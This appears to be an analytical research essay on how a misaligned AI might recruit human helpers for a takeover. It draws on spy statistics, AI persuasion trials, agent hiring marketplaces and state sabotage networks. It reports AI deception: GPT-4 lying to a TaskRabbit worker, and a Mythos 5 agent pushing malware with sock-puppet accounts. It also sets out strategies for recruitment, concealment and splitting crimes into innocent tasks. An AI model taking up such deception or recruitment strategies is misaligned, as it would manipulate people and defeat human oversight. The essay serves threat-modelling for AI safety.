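Suppose a person would gain 30 points from helping the AI (*b*), lose 10 from a guilty conscience (*c*) and lose another 100 if others found out (*s*). If everyone would know, she would lose 110 points by helping, so she refuses. If the chance of discovery is only 5 per cent, her expected loss is 15 points, so she helps. Someone who would lose 40 points from a guilty conscience refuses in either case.

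Anonymity therefore matters only for people who refuse mainly because others would find out. There might be many of them. If one person in 1,000 would help openly and another one in 100 would help only if nobody could ever know, anonymity would increase the number of willing people worldwide from 8.2 million to about 90 million.

Experiments support the idea that people act differently when others are watching. In Solomon Asch's studies of the 1950s, people judged the lengths of lines after hearing others deliberately give wrong answers. They went along with the group about a third of the time when they answered aloud, but much less often when they wrote their answers privately. Milgram found that only four of 40 volunteers continued to the end when two people beside them refused, and that far fewer obeyed when the experimenter gave orders by telephone instead of in person. The telephone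 result suggests that an AI on a screen would have less authority over a reluctant person than someone in the room.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Wilder describes spies as living double lives, which some find exciting and others exhausting. A helper with a secret cannot ask a friend for reassurance, though she could talk to the AI. Stigma also makes willing people hard to find, because they hide their views even from potential recruiters. But disapproval has less effect on people in a group whose members approve of one another. Someone who spends most of her time in an online community devoted to an AI may care more about the community's opinion than her neighbours'.

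Stigma doesn't deter unwitting helpers, because they don't think they are doing anything that deserves it. Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst in Herbig's study, gave secrets to a friend, Tai Shen Kuo, who paid for his trips to Las Vegas and offered him a share in a future consulting business. Bergersen believed the information was going to Taiwan, but Kuo was sending it to China. Bergersen knew he was breaking the law, and said so in a conversation the FBI filmed, but he might have refused had he known the secrets were going to China.

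States already hide behind strangers' accounts when they pay people online for small jobs. An AI could similarly claim to be a rival company, a friendly government or an ordinary criminal. The helper would then weigh only the disapproval they would face for leaking or theft, and would expect none if the job were legal.

### Who would be left

The few people who would knowingly defy everyone else might be too unusual to be much use to an AI. They might be isolated, unstable or unable to keep a job, so employers might seldom give them access to anything important. Wilder offers some support for this. She says espionage usually requires a dysfunctional personality, a personal crisis and an easy opportunity, and that people with such personalities lose more jobs and have more money trouble than others. Of Herbig's 67 spies who began after 1989, 29 had no security clearance when they started,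 including a taekwondo instructor, a truck driver and a pizza parlour clerk.

But 37 of the 67 spies did have a clearance, despite the government's checks. Wilder explains that many people show the warning signs and never spy, so an employer who rejected everyone with a difficult personality would lose many loyal staff. People without access can also work through people who have it. Of the 62 spies in the whole study who had no clearance, 21 had an accomplice with access to secrets.

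A person can also be loyal to the other side before taking the job. In 1984 a graduate student who was already working for Cuba recruited a fellow student, Ana Montes. Montes became the leading Cuba analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency and reported to Havana for 17 years. An AI would need a long time to cultivate a helper like her, but her case shows that a person can hold a very unpopular loyalty and still have a successful career.

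AI companies may also attract people who would rarely apply to other sensitive employers. Someone who thinks AIs are humanity's rightful heirs, for example, has a good reason to work on building them. Suppose one person in 10,000 in the general population would defect to a misaligned AI, such people are ten times as common among applicants to an AI company, and vetting keeps out 80 per cent of them. A company with 5,000 staff would then have one defector on average, and a 63 per cent chance of having at least one. If defectors were no more common among applicants than in the general population, the chance would be about 10 per cent with the same vetting.

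### What the rates imply

If everyone in the world were as loyal as cleared Americans appear to be, about 78,000 people would defect. If they defected at the rate wartime Norwegians did, counting party members as defectors, about 117 million would. The next table uses these rates to calculate the chance of at least one defector in smaller groups. The group of 40 matches the number of staff in the earlier example who could notice a hidden goal in a company's next model.

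| Source of the rate | Chance per person | 40 people | 500 people | 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known American spies, over 20 years with a clearance | 1 in 105,000 | 0.04% | 0.5% | 5% |
| The same, if nine in ten spies escape notice | 1 in 10,500 | 0.4% | 5% | 38% |
| Norwegians who volunteered to fight for Germany | 1 in 600 | 6% | 57% | over 99.9% |
| Members of the Norwegian Nazi party | 1 in 70 | 44% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

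The first two rows seem closer to the truth for an AI that is still hiding, because the people it needs would have passed some kind of vetting and would not be joining a side that had already won. At those rates, a given team of 40 almost certainly contains no defector. But if the AI needs only one defector at any of ten companies with 5,000 staff each, the chance that there is at least one is between 38 and 99 per cent.

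AI companies generally vet their staff less strictly than intelligence agencies, which is a reason to expect a higher rate. The rate also depends on how many people receive an offer. Foreign intelligence services have few recruiters, each of whom risks arrest, so most cleared Americans have probably never been approached by one. An AI that employees used every day could get to know all 5,000 of them, and might find willing people whom no human recruiter would have tried.

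## How well AI systems already recruit and persuade people

AI systems have hired strangers to run errands, and in controlled trials they have changed people's opinions more than expert human persuaders did. But there is no publicly documented case of an AI persuading someone to knowingly betray their employer, their country or the rest of humanity for the AI's sake.

### A marketplace where software hires people

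In early 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4, outside testers checked whether the model could get a human to help it. To get a CAPTCHA solved, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, the model wrote to a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The testers had pointed the model to the site and acted for it there, so it did not recruit the worker entirely by itself.

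AI agents now need much less help to hire people. On RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, an agent can post a task, choose among the applicants and release the payment once it has seen proof of the work. The site claimed 539,000 registered workers within two weeks and now advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but its home page doesn't show how many tasks people have completed. Creating a profile doesn't commit anyone to work, so the total mostly reflects how many people were curious about the site.

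In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, the independent researchers Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) examined the 303 task listings that were publicly visible on 20 February. They found that software had posted 99 of the listings (32.7 per cent) directly, without anyone filling in a web page. The median pay was 25 dollars per worker. The researchers sorted the listings that worried them into six kinds of abuse.

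| Kind of abuse | Listings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering or checking information | 12 | Photographing a place, with proof of the location |
| Fraudulent accounts | 8 | Opening email accounts in bulk |
| Fake popularity on social media | 5 | Following a page for one dollar |
| Misuse of referral bonuses | 5 | Joining a cryptocurrency exchange through the requester's link |
| Impersonation | 4 | Posing as someone else in job interviews |
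| Getting around login checks | 1 | Helping with one-time passcodes |

A person may still be behind a programmatic post. One account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart, which suggests automation, but someone could have done this with a simple script. Mehta and Deshkumar also describe an agent that requested delivery of a cold drink to a man at an exact time and place in Barcelona, with no apparent human review. The listing, which another researcher has reproduced, begins "My human David needs someone to meet him". The man was the agent's own user, so he may well have known about the order.

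Many people applied, but requesters hired very few of them. The 303 listings offered 12,049 places, of which requesters filled 295, or about 2.4 per cent. Mehta and Deshkumar write that 295 is the number of listings wholly or partly filled, but their own breakdown shows that it is the number of places. They also give two totals for applications, 50,953 in the text and 29,953 in a table, so between 100 and 170 people applied for each filled place. One of the researchers applied for a task, followed an Instagram page as it required and sent proof, but never got a reply or any money. Too few requesters were willing to hire and pay people, which an AI with money could easily do.

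A newer study suggests that the market had not become much busier by the summer. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, collected 981 listings on 31 May, all but one of them from RentAHuman. Requesters had cancelled 531 of them, and two rival sites were almost empty. Of the 779 listings that advertised a real task, 72 were labelled as coming from an agent or bot, under only 20 displayed names. Three-quarters of the 72 required someone to act in the physical world, compared with 45 per cent of the listings labelled as human. This is consistent with agents hiring people for things software cannot do, but 30 of the 72 were in one category, research fieldwork, and nobody had verified the labels. YeckehZaare also did not examine whether anyone did the work.

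So an AI agent can pay someone to run an errand, and tens of thousands of people will apply for such a job. It is much less clear how often agents hire people. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, argues that researchers need to repeat the early RentAHuman measurements on other platforms and at other times before generalising about how common this is.

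### Workers who cannot see the purpose

Most of the people who applied could not have known whether a person or a program was hiring them. According to Mehta and Deshkumar, 300 of the 303 listings described the requester as human, including all that came through programmatic channels. Even a worker who knew that the requester was an AI would have seen the task but not the reason for it.

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, considers whether such workers would be guilty of a crime. In criminal law, an innocent agent is a person who unknowingly carries out a crime for someone else. In an old English case, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she gave part of it to their child, not knowing it was poisoned. The child died, and the court convicted Saunders of murder but did not convict his wife. Krook argues that an AI could divide a crime into tasks that are each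 legal and harmless, and give each to a different person. These workers would not be guilty, because they would not know about the crime, though a worker who suspected it and chose not to ask might be.

In the apple case, there was still a murderer to convict. Krook points out that an AI cannot stand trial because it has no legal personality. If it went beyond its instructions, there might be nobody to punish, because its user might not have intended the crime and its developer might not have foreseen it. Neither prison nor stigma would deter innocent agents, since they don't know they are helping to commit a crime.

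Hiding a plan from the people who carry it out works only for tasks that don't reveal their purpose. An errand can look innocent to a courier, but an engineer whom an AI asks to ignore an alarm knows that it is an alarm. The risk of being reported also grows with the number of workers. If each one had an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting a task as suspicious, the chance of at least one report would be about 18 per cent for a plan with ten errands and 87 per cent for one with 100. Yet the police would not learn much from a report of one harmless errand.

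A platform can notice patterns more easily than any one worker can. Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple screening rules on the 303 listings. The rules flagged 52, and the researchers judged 51 of those abusive, although their own table of abuses contains only 35. The rules mostly catch requesters who openly ask for something improper. A filter could stop an AI that split its plan into tasks that each look innocent only by checking the tasks together, which is impossible if the AI spreads them over several platforms.

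### Winning an argument

An AI would need to persuade people where money and concealment were not enough. The best evidence on how well AI persuades comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, and the University of Oxford. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reported four experiments with 6,923 people.

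In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The persuader was either a person or one of several leading AI models, and the researchers did not tell participants which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table shows how many points each kind of human persuader moved opinions beyond the control conversation, and how many more points AI moved them.

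| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best from a tournament of 1,154 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the proposals, had three weeks' notice and could win up to £1,000. In coaching, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. None of the people in the first two experiments did better than the AI average.

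The AI's lead seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, the number of factual claims in its average conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were bad at telling false claims from true ones and found both about equally persuasive.

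In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more, and people who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more.

These effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human canvassers' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. A recruit who agreed to something in March might therefore no longer be convinced by August. An AI could keep talking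 to them at almost no cost, but nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations maintain the effect.

A shift of thirteen points is large in politics but might be very small in recruitment. It would move someone who rates a proposal at 45 to 58, from mild opposition to mild support. Someone who rates helping an AI against humanity at 2 would reach 15 and still refuse. The trial gives some reason to doubt this, since 48 per cent of the people who had opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human. But the debaters had picked proposals they thought they could win on, and the participants lost nothing by changing their minds. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that earlier studies found little connection between how much AI changed people's attitudes and how much it changed their behaviour.

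The participants were also paid volunteers who had agreed to have the conversation. A stranger who got an unexpected message from an AI might delete it. This is less of an obstacle for an AI that a company's staff already consult all day.

### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source program to accept a code change. Many widely used programs are open source, so anyone can read the code and propose changes, but a maintainer decides which ones to accept. The agent was part of an AISI test of how well agents could break into a simulated computer network. AISI had deliberately given the agents full internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with cyberattacks, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*.

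One agent, running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5, wrongly concluded that a real open-source project was connected to its target. It proposed a change that would add malicious code to the project. Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas who had no part in the test, noticed the code and warned the maintainer. The agent replied that it had left the code in by accident after private testing, and kept pressing for approval. It wrote, "I don't think your warning is fair" (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). It then joined the discussion from a second account, posing as a user who had checked the change independently and wanted it.

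Demir did not realise that he was arguing with an AI agent. SC Media reports that he began to doubt his conclusion when two people seemed to disagree with him. He ran the code in a safe environment, used Anthropic's Claude to help assess it and found that he had been right. The maintainer rejected the change. The agent had also sent deceptive emails to two developers, which also failed.

Across 122 runs of the tests, AISI found 19 occasions on which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people, in a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. AISI nevertheless described the behaviour as more severe than it had expected, according to Scientific American.

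The incident shows that an agent can, without being told to, identify the person whose consent it needs and invent other people to pressure them, like the group in Asch's experiments. But the agent tried to deceive the maintainer rather than recruit a knowing ally, and it failed because one bystander checked. A single published failure is weak evidence of how often such attempts would succeed, especially against maintainers who haven't been warned.

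### Taking orders from a machine

Experiments have given mixed results on whether people would obey an AI that openly gave them orders. In four experiments with 1,701 participants in total, Lukas Lanz, Roman Briker and Fabiola Gerpott found that people consistently followed unethical instructions less often from an AI supervisor than from a human one. One reason seems to be that they saw the AI as having less of a mind.

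Other researchers found no such reluctance. The behavioural scientist Margarita Leib and her colleagues ran a study in which participants could earn more by lying about a die roll. Advice that encouraged lying made them lie more, whether a person or a language model had written it, and even when they knew it came from a machine. Polish psychologists repeated a shortened version of Milgram's obedience experiment with a humanoid robot giving the orders, and about nine in ten participants continued to the end, as with a human experimenter.

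The results may differ because Leib's participants received permission for something already in their interest, and the robot had the authority of the scientists who had put it in the room. Lanz's AI, by contrast, had to establish its own authority. If so, an AI would get more obedience by speaking through a human boss or as part of a respected institution than by giving orders in its own name.

People seem comfortable with AI as a job interviewer. Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel studied 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines, some of whom were interviewed by an AI voice agent and others by a human recruiter. Human recruiters then decided whom to hire. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12 per cent more job offers, and when applicants could choose their interviewer, 78 per cent chose the AI.

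Trials of AI as a manager are much smaller. In 2025 Anthropic let a version of Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Staff of a partner company, Andon Labs, restocked the shelves at the AI's request. The shop lost money, partly because customers talked the AI into giving discounts and selling goods at a loss. At one point the AI claimed that it would deliver orders in person. In 2026 Andon Labs gave an AI agent a shop in the same city. The agent advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two people, with Andon Labs as their legal employer.

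These workers took instructions from an AI, but they knew a company was behind it and would pay them. If the AI had told them to do something criminal, they could have called the company. The first shop also suggests that an AI recruiter might be easy to cheat, since a helper who could talk it into a discount might also talk it into paying for work nobody had done.

### Testing for a knowing betrayal

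The closest case to a knowing betrayal encouraged by an AI is probably that of Jaswant Singh Chail. In December 2021 he told a Replika chatbot companion that he meant to kill the Queen. Krook quotes its reply, "That's very wise". Police arrested Chail in the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, and he later admitted an offence under the Treason Act. The judge thought the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he acted. But Chail was mentally ill and had come up with the plan himself, and the chatbot wasn't using him to pursue a goal of its own. At most, the case suggests that a chatbot's approval can help someone carry out an intention they already have.

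An AI might also coerce people with threats. Krook cites a test in which an AI system threatened to reveal a user's affair, but the user was fictional, so the test could not measure whether a real person would have given in. States and criminal gangs get people they have never met to commit serious crimes for money, which is a reason to think an AI could too. However, those recruits generally believe they are working for humans.

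A laboratory experiment could measure willingness to betray with stakes small enough to be ethical. Researchers could put volunteers in teams of ten and promise each member £50 if nobody on the team gives away a code word. A recruiter would then privately offer one member £100 for it. By accepting, she would gain £50 overall and cost her teammates £450 in total. The researchers would randomly vary whether the recruiter was a person, an AI that said it was an AI, or an AI posing as a person, and whether the team would learn who had betrayed it. Volunteers might treat this as a game and accept far more often than they would in real life, but the comparison would still show whether people are as willing to betray others for an AI as for a human, and whether secrecy matters more when the recruiter is an AI.

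An employer could come closer to the real situation by having an AI make improper offers to its own staff, much as companies now send employees fake phishing emails. Staff would have to agree to such tests in advance, and the sample would have to be very large. If none of 500 employees accepted, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6 per cent. If one person in 1,000 were willing, an employer would need to test about 3,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one acceptance. If the rate were one in 10,500, the figure for American spies assuming nine in ten escape notice, it would need to test about 31,500.

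The same test would much more easily measure how many of the people who refuse an offer report it. If one in five did, an AI that approached ten unwilling people would have an 89 per cent chance of being reported at least once.

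## Managing human recruits from a distance

A person who agreed to help an AI might still take the money and disappear, do the job badly or go to the police. Economists study such problems with a model in which a principal wants something done and an agent, who has their own interests and knows things the principal does not, does it. A handler, meaning whoever recruits, instructs, pays and checks a secret recruit, is a principal who lacks most of the remedies an ordinary employer has.

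A handler can't easily tell good recruits from bad ones. If he offers €1,000 for a crime, a skilled electrician who can earn that legally in a few days will ignore him, while someone with debts and no skills may accept. The offer attracts the wrong people, a problem economists call adverse selection. Once hired, the recruit may cut corners or lie about what he has done, which economists call moral hazard. This is harder to detect from another country, where the handler mostly sees what the recruit chooses to send.

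A recruit who is paid first has no reason to do the work, and a handler who already has the work has no reason to pay. Courts normally discourage such cheating, but neither side can sue to enforce an agreement to commit a crime. Suppose a recruit is offered €1,000 on completion and would want at least €400 for the trouble and danger. She will accept only if she thinks the chance of being paid is above 40 per cent.

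A recruit may also be an informer from the start or become one after changing their mind. Careful vetting would reduce that danger, but it takes time, and every conversation gives the recruit more to report.

### What one more recruit costs

Suppose a handler needs one person to complete a job and tries recruits one after another. Each recruit has a 10 per cent chance of completing it and a 20 per cent chance of exposing the operation, by informing or getting caught by the police. Otherwise, the recruit does nothing useful. These figures are invented, but the pattern in the table holds for other figures.

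| Recruits | Chance of at least one exposure | Chance of success if the handler can carry on after an exposure | Chance of success if the first exposure ends the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 67% | 41% | 28% |
| 10 | 89% | 65% | 32% |
| 20 | 99% | 88% | 33% |
| 40 | over 99.9% | 99% | 33% |

The last column never exceeds one third, because each recruit is twice as likely to end the operation as to complete the job. A tenth recruit therefore adds almost nothing to the handler's chance of success. If he could halve the risk of exposure by choosing people more carefully, that chance could rise to one half. A handler who can survive exposure has much less reason to be careful, because he can hire many poor recruits cheaply and one of them will probably succeed.

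### Russia's recruits in Europe

Russia manages its recruits like a handler who can survive exposure. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, European governments expelled many Russian intelligence officers, and Russia turned to strangers, many of them recruited online, to carry out sabotage in countries that support Ukraine. *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), from the ICCT, a research centre in The Hague, counts 151 incidents up to February 2026 and identifies 172 people who took part. About 95 per cent had no formal tie to Russian intelligence, and nearly all acted at least partly for money. *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, from RUSI, a British defence research institute, lists offers ranging from a few dollars for graffiti to $10,000 for serious crimes such as murder.

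It is hard to say how often these recruits succeed. *Russia maintains network for hybrid warfare in Europe* (Vlasenko, 2025) reports an earlier version of the ICCT count, in which recruits carried out 89 of 110 attacks and the authorities foiled the other 21. That 81 per cent success rate is almost certainly too high, because governments often keep foiled plots secret. According to Novinite's *Wagner Operatives Recruited to Carry Out Sabotage Across Europe*, European security services say they have prevented more attacks than have succeeded. If they are right, fewer than half of the attempts worked, and some of the successful ones took no more skill than pouring paint over a monument.

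The recruits' work was often poor. In Lithuania in September 2024, two men who had travelled from Spain tried to burn equipment at a company that supplied Ukraine, but could not set it alight. The network also sent a third man to inspect the damage, which let the handlers check the work but added one more person whom the police could arrest.

Handlers also cheated their recruits. The 18-year-old who set fire to an IKEA store in Vilnius in 2024 received a used car instead of the €10,000 he had expected, and RUSI reports that some recruits got nothing. A cheated saboteur cannot warn others without confessing, so a handler can keep cheating recruits and still find new ones.

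Russia has lost little when its recruits have failed. Participants in the workshop behind RUSI's paper said that even a failed attack can spread fear, occupy the police and reveal how a country responds. The recruits suffer most of the consequences. Poland's security agency opened 69 espionage investigations in 2024 and 2025, as many as from 1991 to 2023, according to Notes from Poland (2026). Polskie Radio reports that the agency has detained 62 people since the invasion of Ukraine.

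The Polish agency nevertheless believes that Russia is moving from one-time recruits to more "professional" operations that draw on organised crime (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), which suggests that cheap recruits could not do everything Russia wanted. *Mapping Russia's covert low-level agent networks in Europe* (Schuurman, 2026) studied 145 of these recruits and found that more than a third had taken part in several operations, so they were less disposable than their reputation suggests. Handlers who cannot judge strangers in advance have good reason to keep using those who prove useful.

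Recruits who believed in the cause seem to have done better work than those motivated by money alone. ICCT identified 26 recruits with clear pro-Kremlin views. They often earned several thousand euros, apparently because they were willing to attempt more ambitious attacks. Some had approached Russian intelligence themselves.

### Iran's recruits in Israel

Iran has recruited Israelis in much the same way, but with less success. The Washington Institute's *Spy Versus Spy* documents at least 31 plots between 2013 and 2025, with more than 45 Israeli participants, of whom prosecutors had indicted 35. The recruits photographed bases, sprayed graffiti and lit fires, but none carried out a successful assassination, though Israeli authorities say they stopped several at the last minute. Some recruits were planning a murder only nine days after they were first hired, which left little time to find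 out whether they were capable of it.

The Jerusalem Post reports that Israel's domestic security agency, the Shin Bet, thwarted 120 Iranian spying incidents in 2025 and that prosecutors indicted 25 people. By May 2026, at least 60 Israelis had been charged, according to International Business Times UK's *At Least 60 Israelis Have Now Been Charged With Spying for Iran*, which also says that Iranian agents had sent thousands of messages to find them. Most of the cases have not concluded.

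Accounts differ on whether the recruits knew who they were working for. According to the Washington Institute, the Israelis in 25 of the 31 plots knew or at least suspected that it was Iran. New Lines Magazine cites reporting in the Israeli newspaper Haaretz that most of a group of detainees were "clueless" and thought they had found legitimate work. The two accounts may cover different people. Or they may describe much the same state of mind at different stages, since many recruits in the first group told themselves that what they did fell short of real espionage.

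None of the detainees that New Lines Magazine describes had access to classified information, but Iran approaches so many people that it has occasionally reached someone with useful access. Fabian's *IDF soldier charged over spying for Iran in exchange for cryptocurrency* describes an Israeli soldier whom prosecutors charged in October 2026, and who had allegedly reported to an Iranian handler for about a year on his unit, military bases and his comrades. Military service is compulsory for most Israelis, so a recruiter who contacts enough young people there will eventually find a soldier. Contacting young people at random would be a much worse way to find an engineer at a particular AI company.

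The Washington Institute says that Israel, by contrast, slowly vets and trains the people it recruits inside Iran. In June 2025, Iranians working for Israel helped smuggle in vehicles that attacked Iranian air defences at the start of a 12-day war, and officials told ProPublica that commando attacks inside the country were pivotal to the airstrikes. Those recruits had to do particular things at a particular time, and one informer could have ruined years of preparation.

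### Hosting laptops for North Korea

North Korea's helpers in the United States worked more reliably than the saboteurs, probably because their handlers could see whether they had done the work. North Koreans posing as Americans took remote IT jobs at American companies, and the helpers kept the laptops the companies sent running in their homes so that the workers appeared to be in the country. If a helper failed to keep a laptop running, the worker abroad knew at once.

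Christina Chapman's home in Arizona served workers who had gotten jobs at more than 300 companies, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes a separate operation that used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans to reach more than 100 companies. The hosts received a small share of the money, based on figures for three of them.

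| Host | Revenue from the jobs | Host's own takings | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christina Chapman | Over $17 million | About $177,000 | 102 months |
| Erick Prince | Nearly $950,000 | $89,000 | 18 months |
| Matthew Knoot | Over $250,000 | $15,100 | 18 months |

Fortune (2025) reported the amounts that Chapman charged, and CyberScoop reported those for the two men. Knoot earned roughly $1,200 for each of the 13 or so months he ran his operation, or about $840 for each month of his sentence. He and Prince were the seventh and eighth laptop farm operators to go to prison in 2026, according to Daily Security Review's *Two Americans Jailed for Running North Korean IT Worker Laptop Farms*.

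The arrests hurt the hosts, but much of the money had already gone abroad. Of these cases, this is the most worrying example of what an AI might do, because a few people doing physical work gave the handlers continuous access to hundreds of companies. But the work was very simple. A host who can keep laptops switched on may not be able to maintain a power station, though an AI could tell remotely whether the station was running.

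### Guided attackers and hired teenagers

Planners for the Islamic State guided attackers they had never met, with uneven results. The researchers Seamus Hughes and Alexander Meleagrou-Hitchens counted 38 plots and attacks in the United States that the group had inspired between March 2014 and March 2017, at least eight of which involved online contact with such a planner. In Texas in 2015, two men opened fire outside an exhibition of cartoons of Muhammad and wounded a guard before police killed them. One of the men had been exchanging messages with both a planner and an undercover FBI agent. In 2016, the planner Rachid Kassim was in contact with two 19-year-olds who murdered a priest in France, and with a group of women who failed to blow up a car near Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris.

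A badly paid attacker can still do terrible harm if the task requires no access or precision. In March 2024, four gunmen killed about 145 people at a concert hall near Moscow. Police caught all four within a day. One said under interrogation that someone he knew only through messages had promised him half a million roubles, about $5,000. His statement is weak evidence, because the interrogators appear to have tortured the suspects.

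Criminal networks in Scandinavia and elsewhere now hire teenagers online to shoot people or plant bombs. Swedish prosecutors counted 102 murder-related cases with suspects under 15 in the first eight months of 2024, up from 31 in the same period of 2023. Europol, the European Union's police agency, reported in December 2025 that a task force on such hired violence had made 193 arrests in six months. Of those arrested, 63 were suspected of planning or carrying out attacks, 84 of recruiting, 40 of helping in other ways and only six of ordering the violence. The figures don't show how many orders the teenagers carried out, but some have attacked the wrong address or the wrong person.

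When a recruit cheats a gang, members nearby can threaten him or his family. Russian and Iranian handlers mostly lack people who can do this. According to the Washington Institute, Iranian agents allegedly told one recruit in Israel, Moti Maman, to intimidate others who had failed to complete their missions. An AI would also need someone nearby to carry out a physical threat, and would then have to manage that person too.

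### What an AI handler would do better

Human handlers have time for only a few recruits each. If a recruit takes two hours of attention a week, one full-time handler can manage about 20, and 1,000 recruits would need 50 handlers who speak the right languages. An AI could assign each recruit a separate copy of itself that remembered every conversation and answered at any hour. It could also spend months getting to know somebody before asking for anything. Israel's slow vetting is expensive because it uses skilled officers, and an AI might vet thousands of people for the price of the computing.

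But a handler can't always tell from conversation who a recruit really is. The Week's *The secret lives of Russian saboteurs* mentions an undercover journalist who posed as a 26-year-old Estonian looking for work, and a police officer could do the same. Police could also use AI to play hundreds of willing recruits at once, with as little effort as the handler. In the earlier example, suppose that half of all recruits were police decoys who always exposed the operation. If the first exposure ended it, the handler's chance of success would never exceed 8 per cent, compared with 33 per cent without decoys.

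An AI would also have trouble checking physical work. It could ask for photographs, but a recruit with an image generator could fake them. It could hire a second stranger to inspect the first one's work, as the Russian network did in Lithuania, but it would then have to trust the inspector. Checking is less of a problem when the result is visible over a network, as it was with the laptops.

An AI would leave more evidence than a human spy who meets people in person. Recruits keep messages, and payments can link people who have never met. RUSI describes a case in which analysts traced payments to three saboteurs back to a single source, although such tracing usually happens only after an arrest. If the AI ran on a company's servers, the company might also have a record of the AI's messages. Copies of the same model might write in similar ways, which could help investigators connect cases that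 looked separate.

### Why a recruit might not believe an AI

A recruit who knew she was dealing with an AI would have to decide whether it would keep its word. Suppose it promises a technician $10 million once it has taken over. She thinks the takeover has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding, and that the AI has a 10 per cent chance of paying her if it does. The promise is worth 0.05 × 0.1 × $10 million, or $50,000, before she considers the risk of prison. It's worth less if she doubts that dollars would buy anything under AI rule.

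Even if the AI in this example sincerely meant to pay the technician, she would have reason to think payment unlikely. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that states sometimes go to war because a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength later. An AI planning a takeover would have an extreme form of this problem, because once it had taken over, no court could enforce its debt to the technician and she could no longer harm it by changing sides. Karnofsky's AIs sincerely promise to treat their human allies well, but they would still have to convince people who cannot inspect their intentions.

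The promise would be more believable if the AI expected to need human workers for another ten years, because it would then have a reason to let them see that it rewarded its helpers. It could also pay in instalments, so that neither side ever had much to gain by cheating. Some people already trust AI systems a great deal, as the campaign to keep GPT-4o showed, and might not make the technician's calculation at all.

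The AI would also have to prove who it was, because someone who received a message from an AI seeking allies against humanity would have good reason to suspect a prank or a trap. Google Cloud describes websites that pretended to recruit for Israeli intelligence, and its analysts suspect that Iranian counter-intelligence used them to find disloyal Iranians.

These doubts apply mainly to defectors. An unwitting helper who thinks he is working for an ordinary company only needs to believe that the company will pay, and a marketplace such as RentAHuman can hold the money until he finishes. An AI could therefore avoid the credibility problem for any job that looks innocent, but not when it needed an insider to do something no honest employer would ask for.

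### Whether an AI could afford to lose recruits

Most of the recruits in the Russian and Iranian cases were unskilled, many failed, and the police caught a large number of them. An AI takeover would also need more from its helpers than a sabotage campaign does. A fire at almost any warehouse can serve Russia's purposes, while an AI might need a particular door opened or a particular machine repaired.

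Suppose the AI needed ten such jobs done, all of them essential, and hired 20 people for each. At the rates in the earlier example, each job would have an 88 per cent chance of success, but the chance that all ten succeeded would be only about 27 per cent. About 40 of the 200 recruits would have informed or been caught by the police.

But those 40 arrests might not harm the AI. Some of Russia's recruits did not know they were working for Moscow, so they could not have told the police. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 and, according to ICCT, rarely identified who was responsible. Police who caught an AI's recruit would find messages from an anonymous handler and probably suspect a foreign state or a gang. Even failed attempts would help the AI if it only wanted to cause confusion while it did something more important elsewhere.

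How much an arrest would harm the AI depends on what people could do if they traced the recruit back to it. Polish police can't arrest a Russian officer in Moscow, and his government can deny everything. An AI hiding on rented servers has no such protection, because people who found it could shut it down and search for other copies. While it was hiding, it would have to choose its helpers as carefully as Israel did in Iran, and would probably use few of them. Once it had a site that governments hesitated to attack, like the headquarters in Karnofsky's essay, it could recruit as carelessly as Russia does.

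## How often small secret groups and lone individuals are caught

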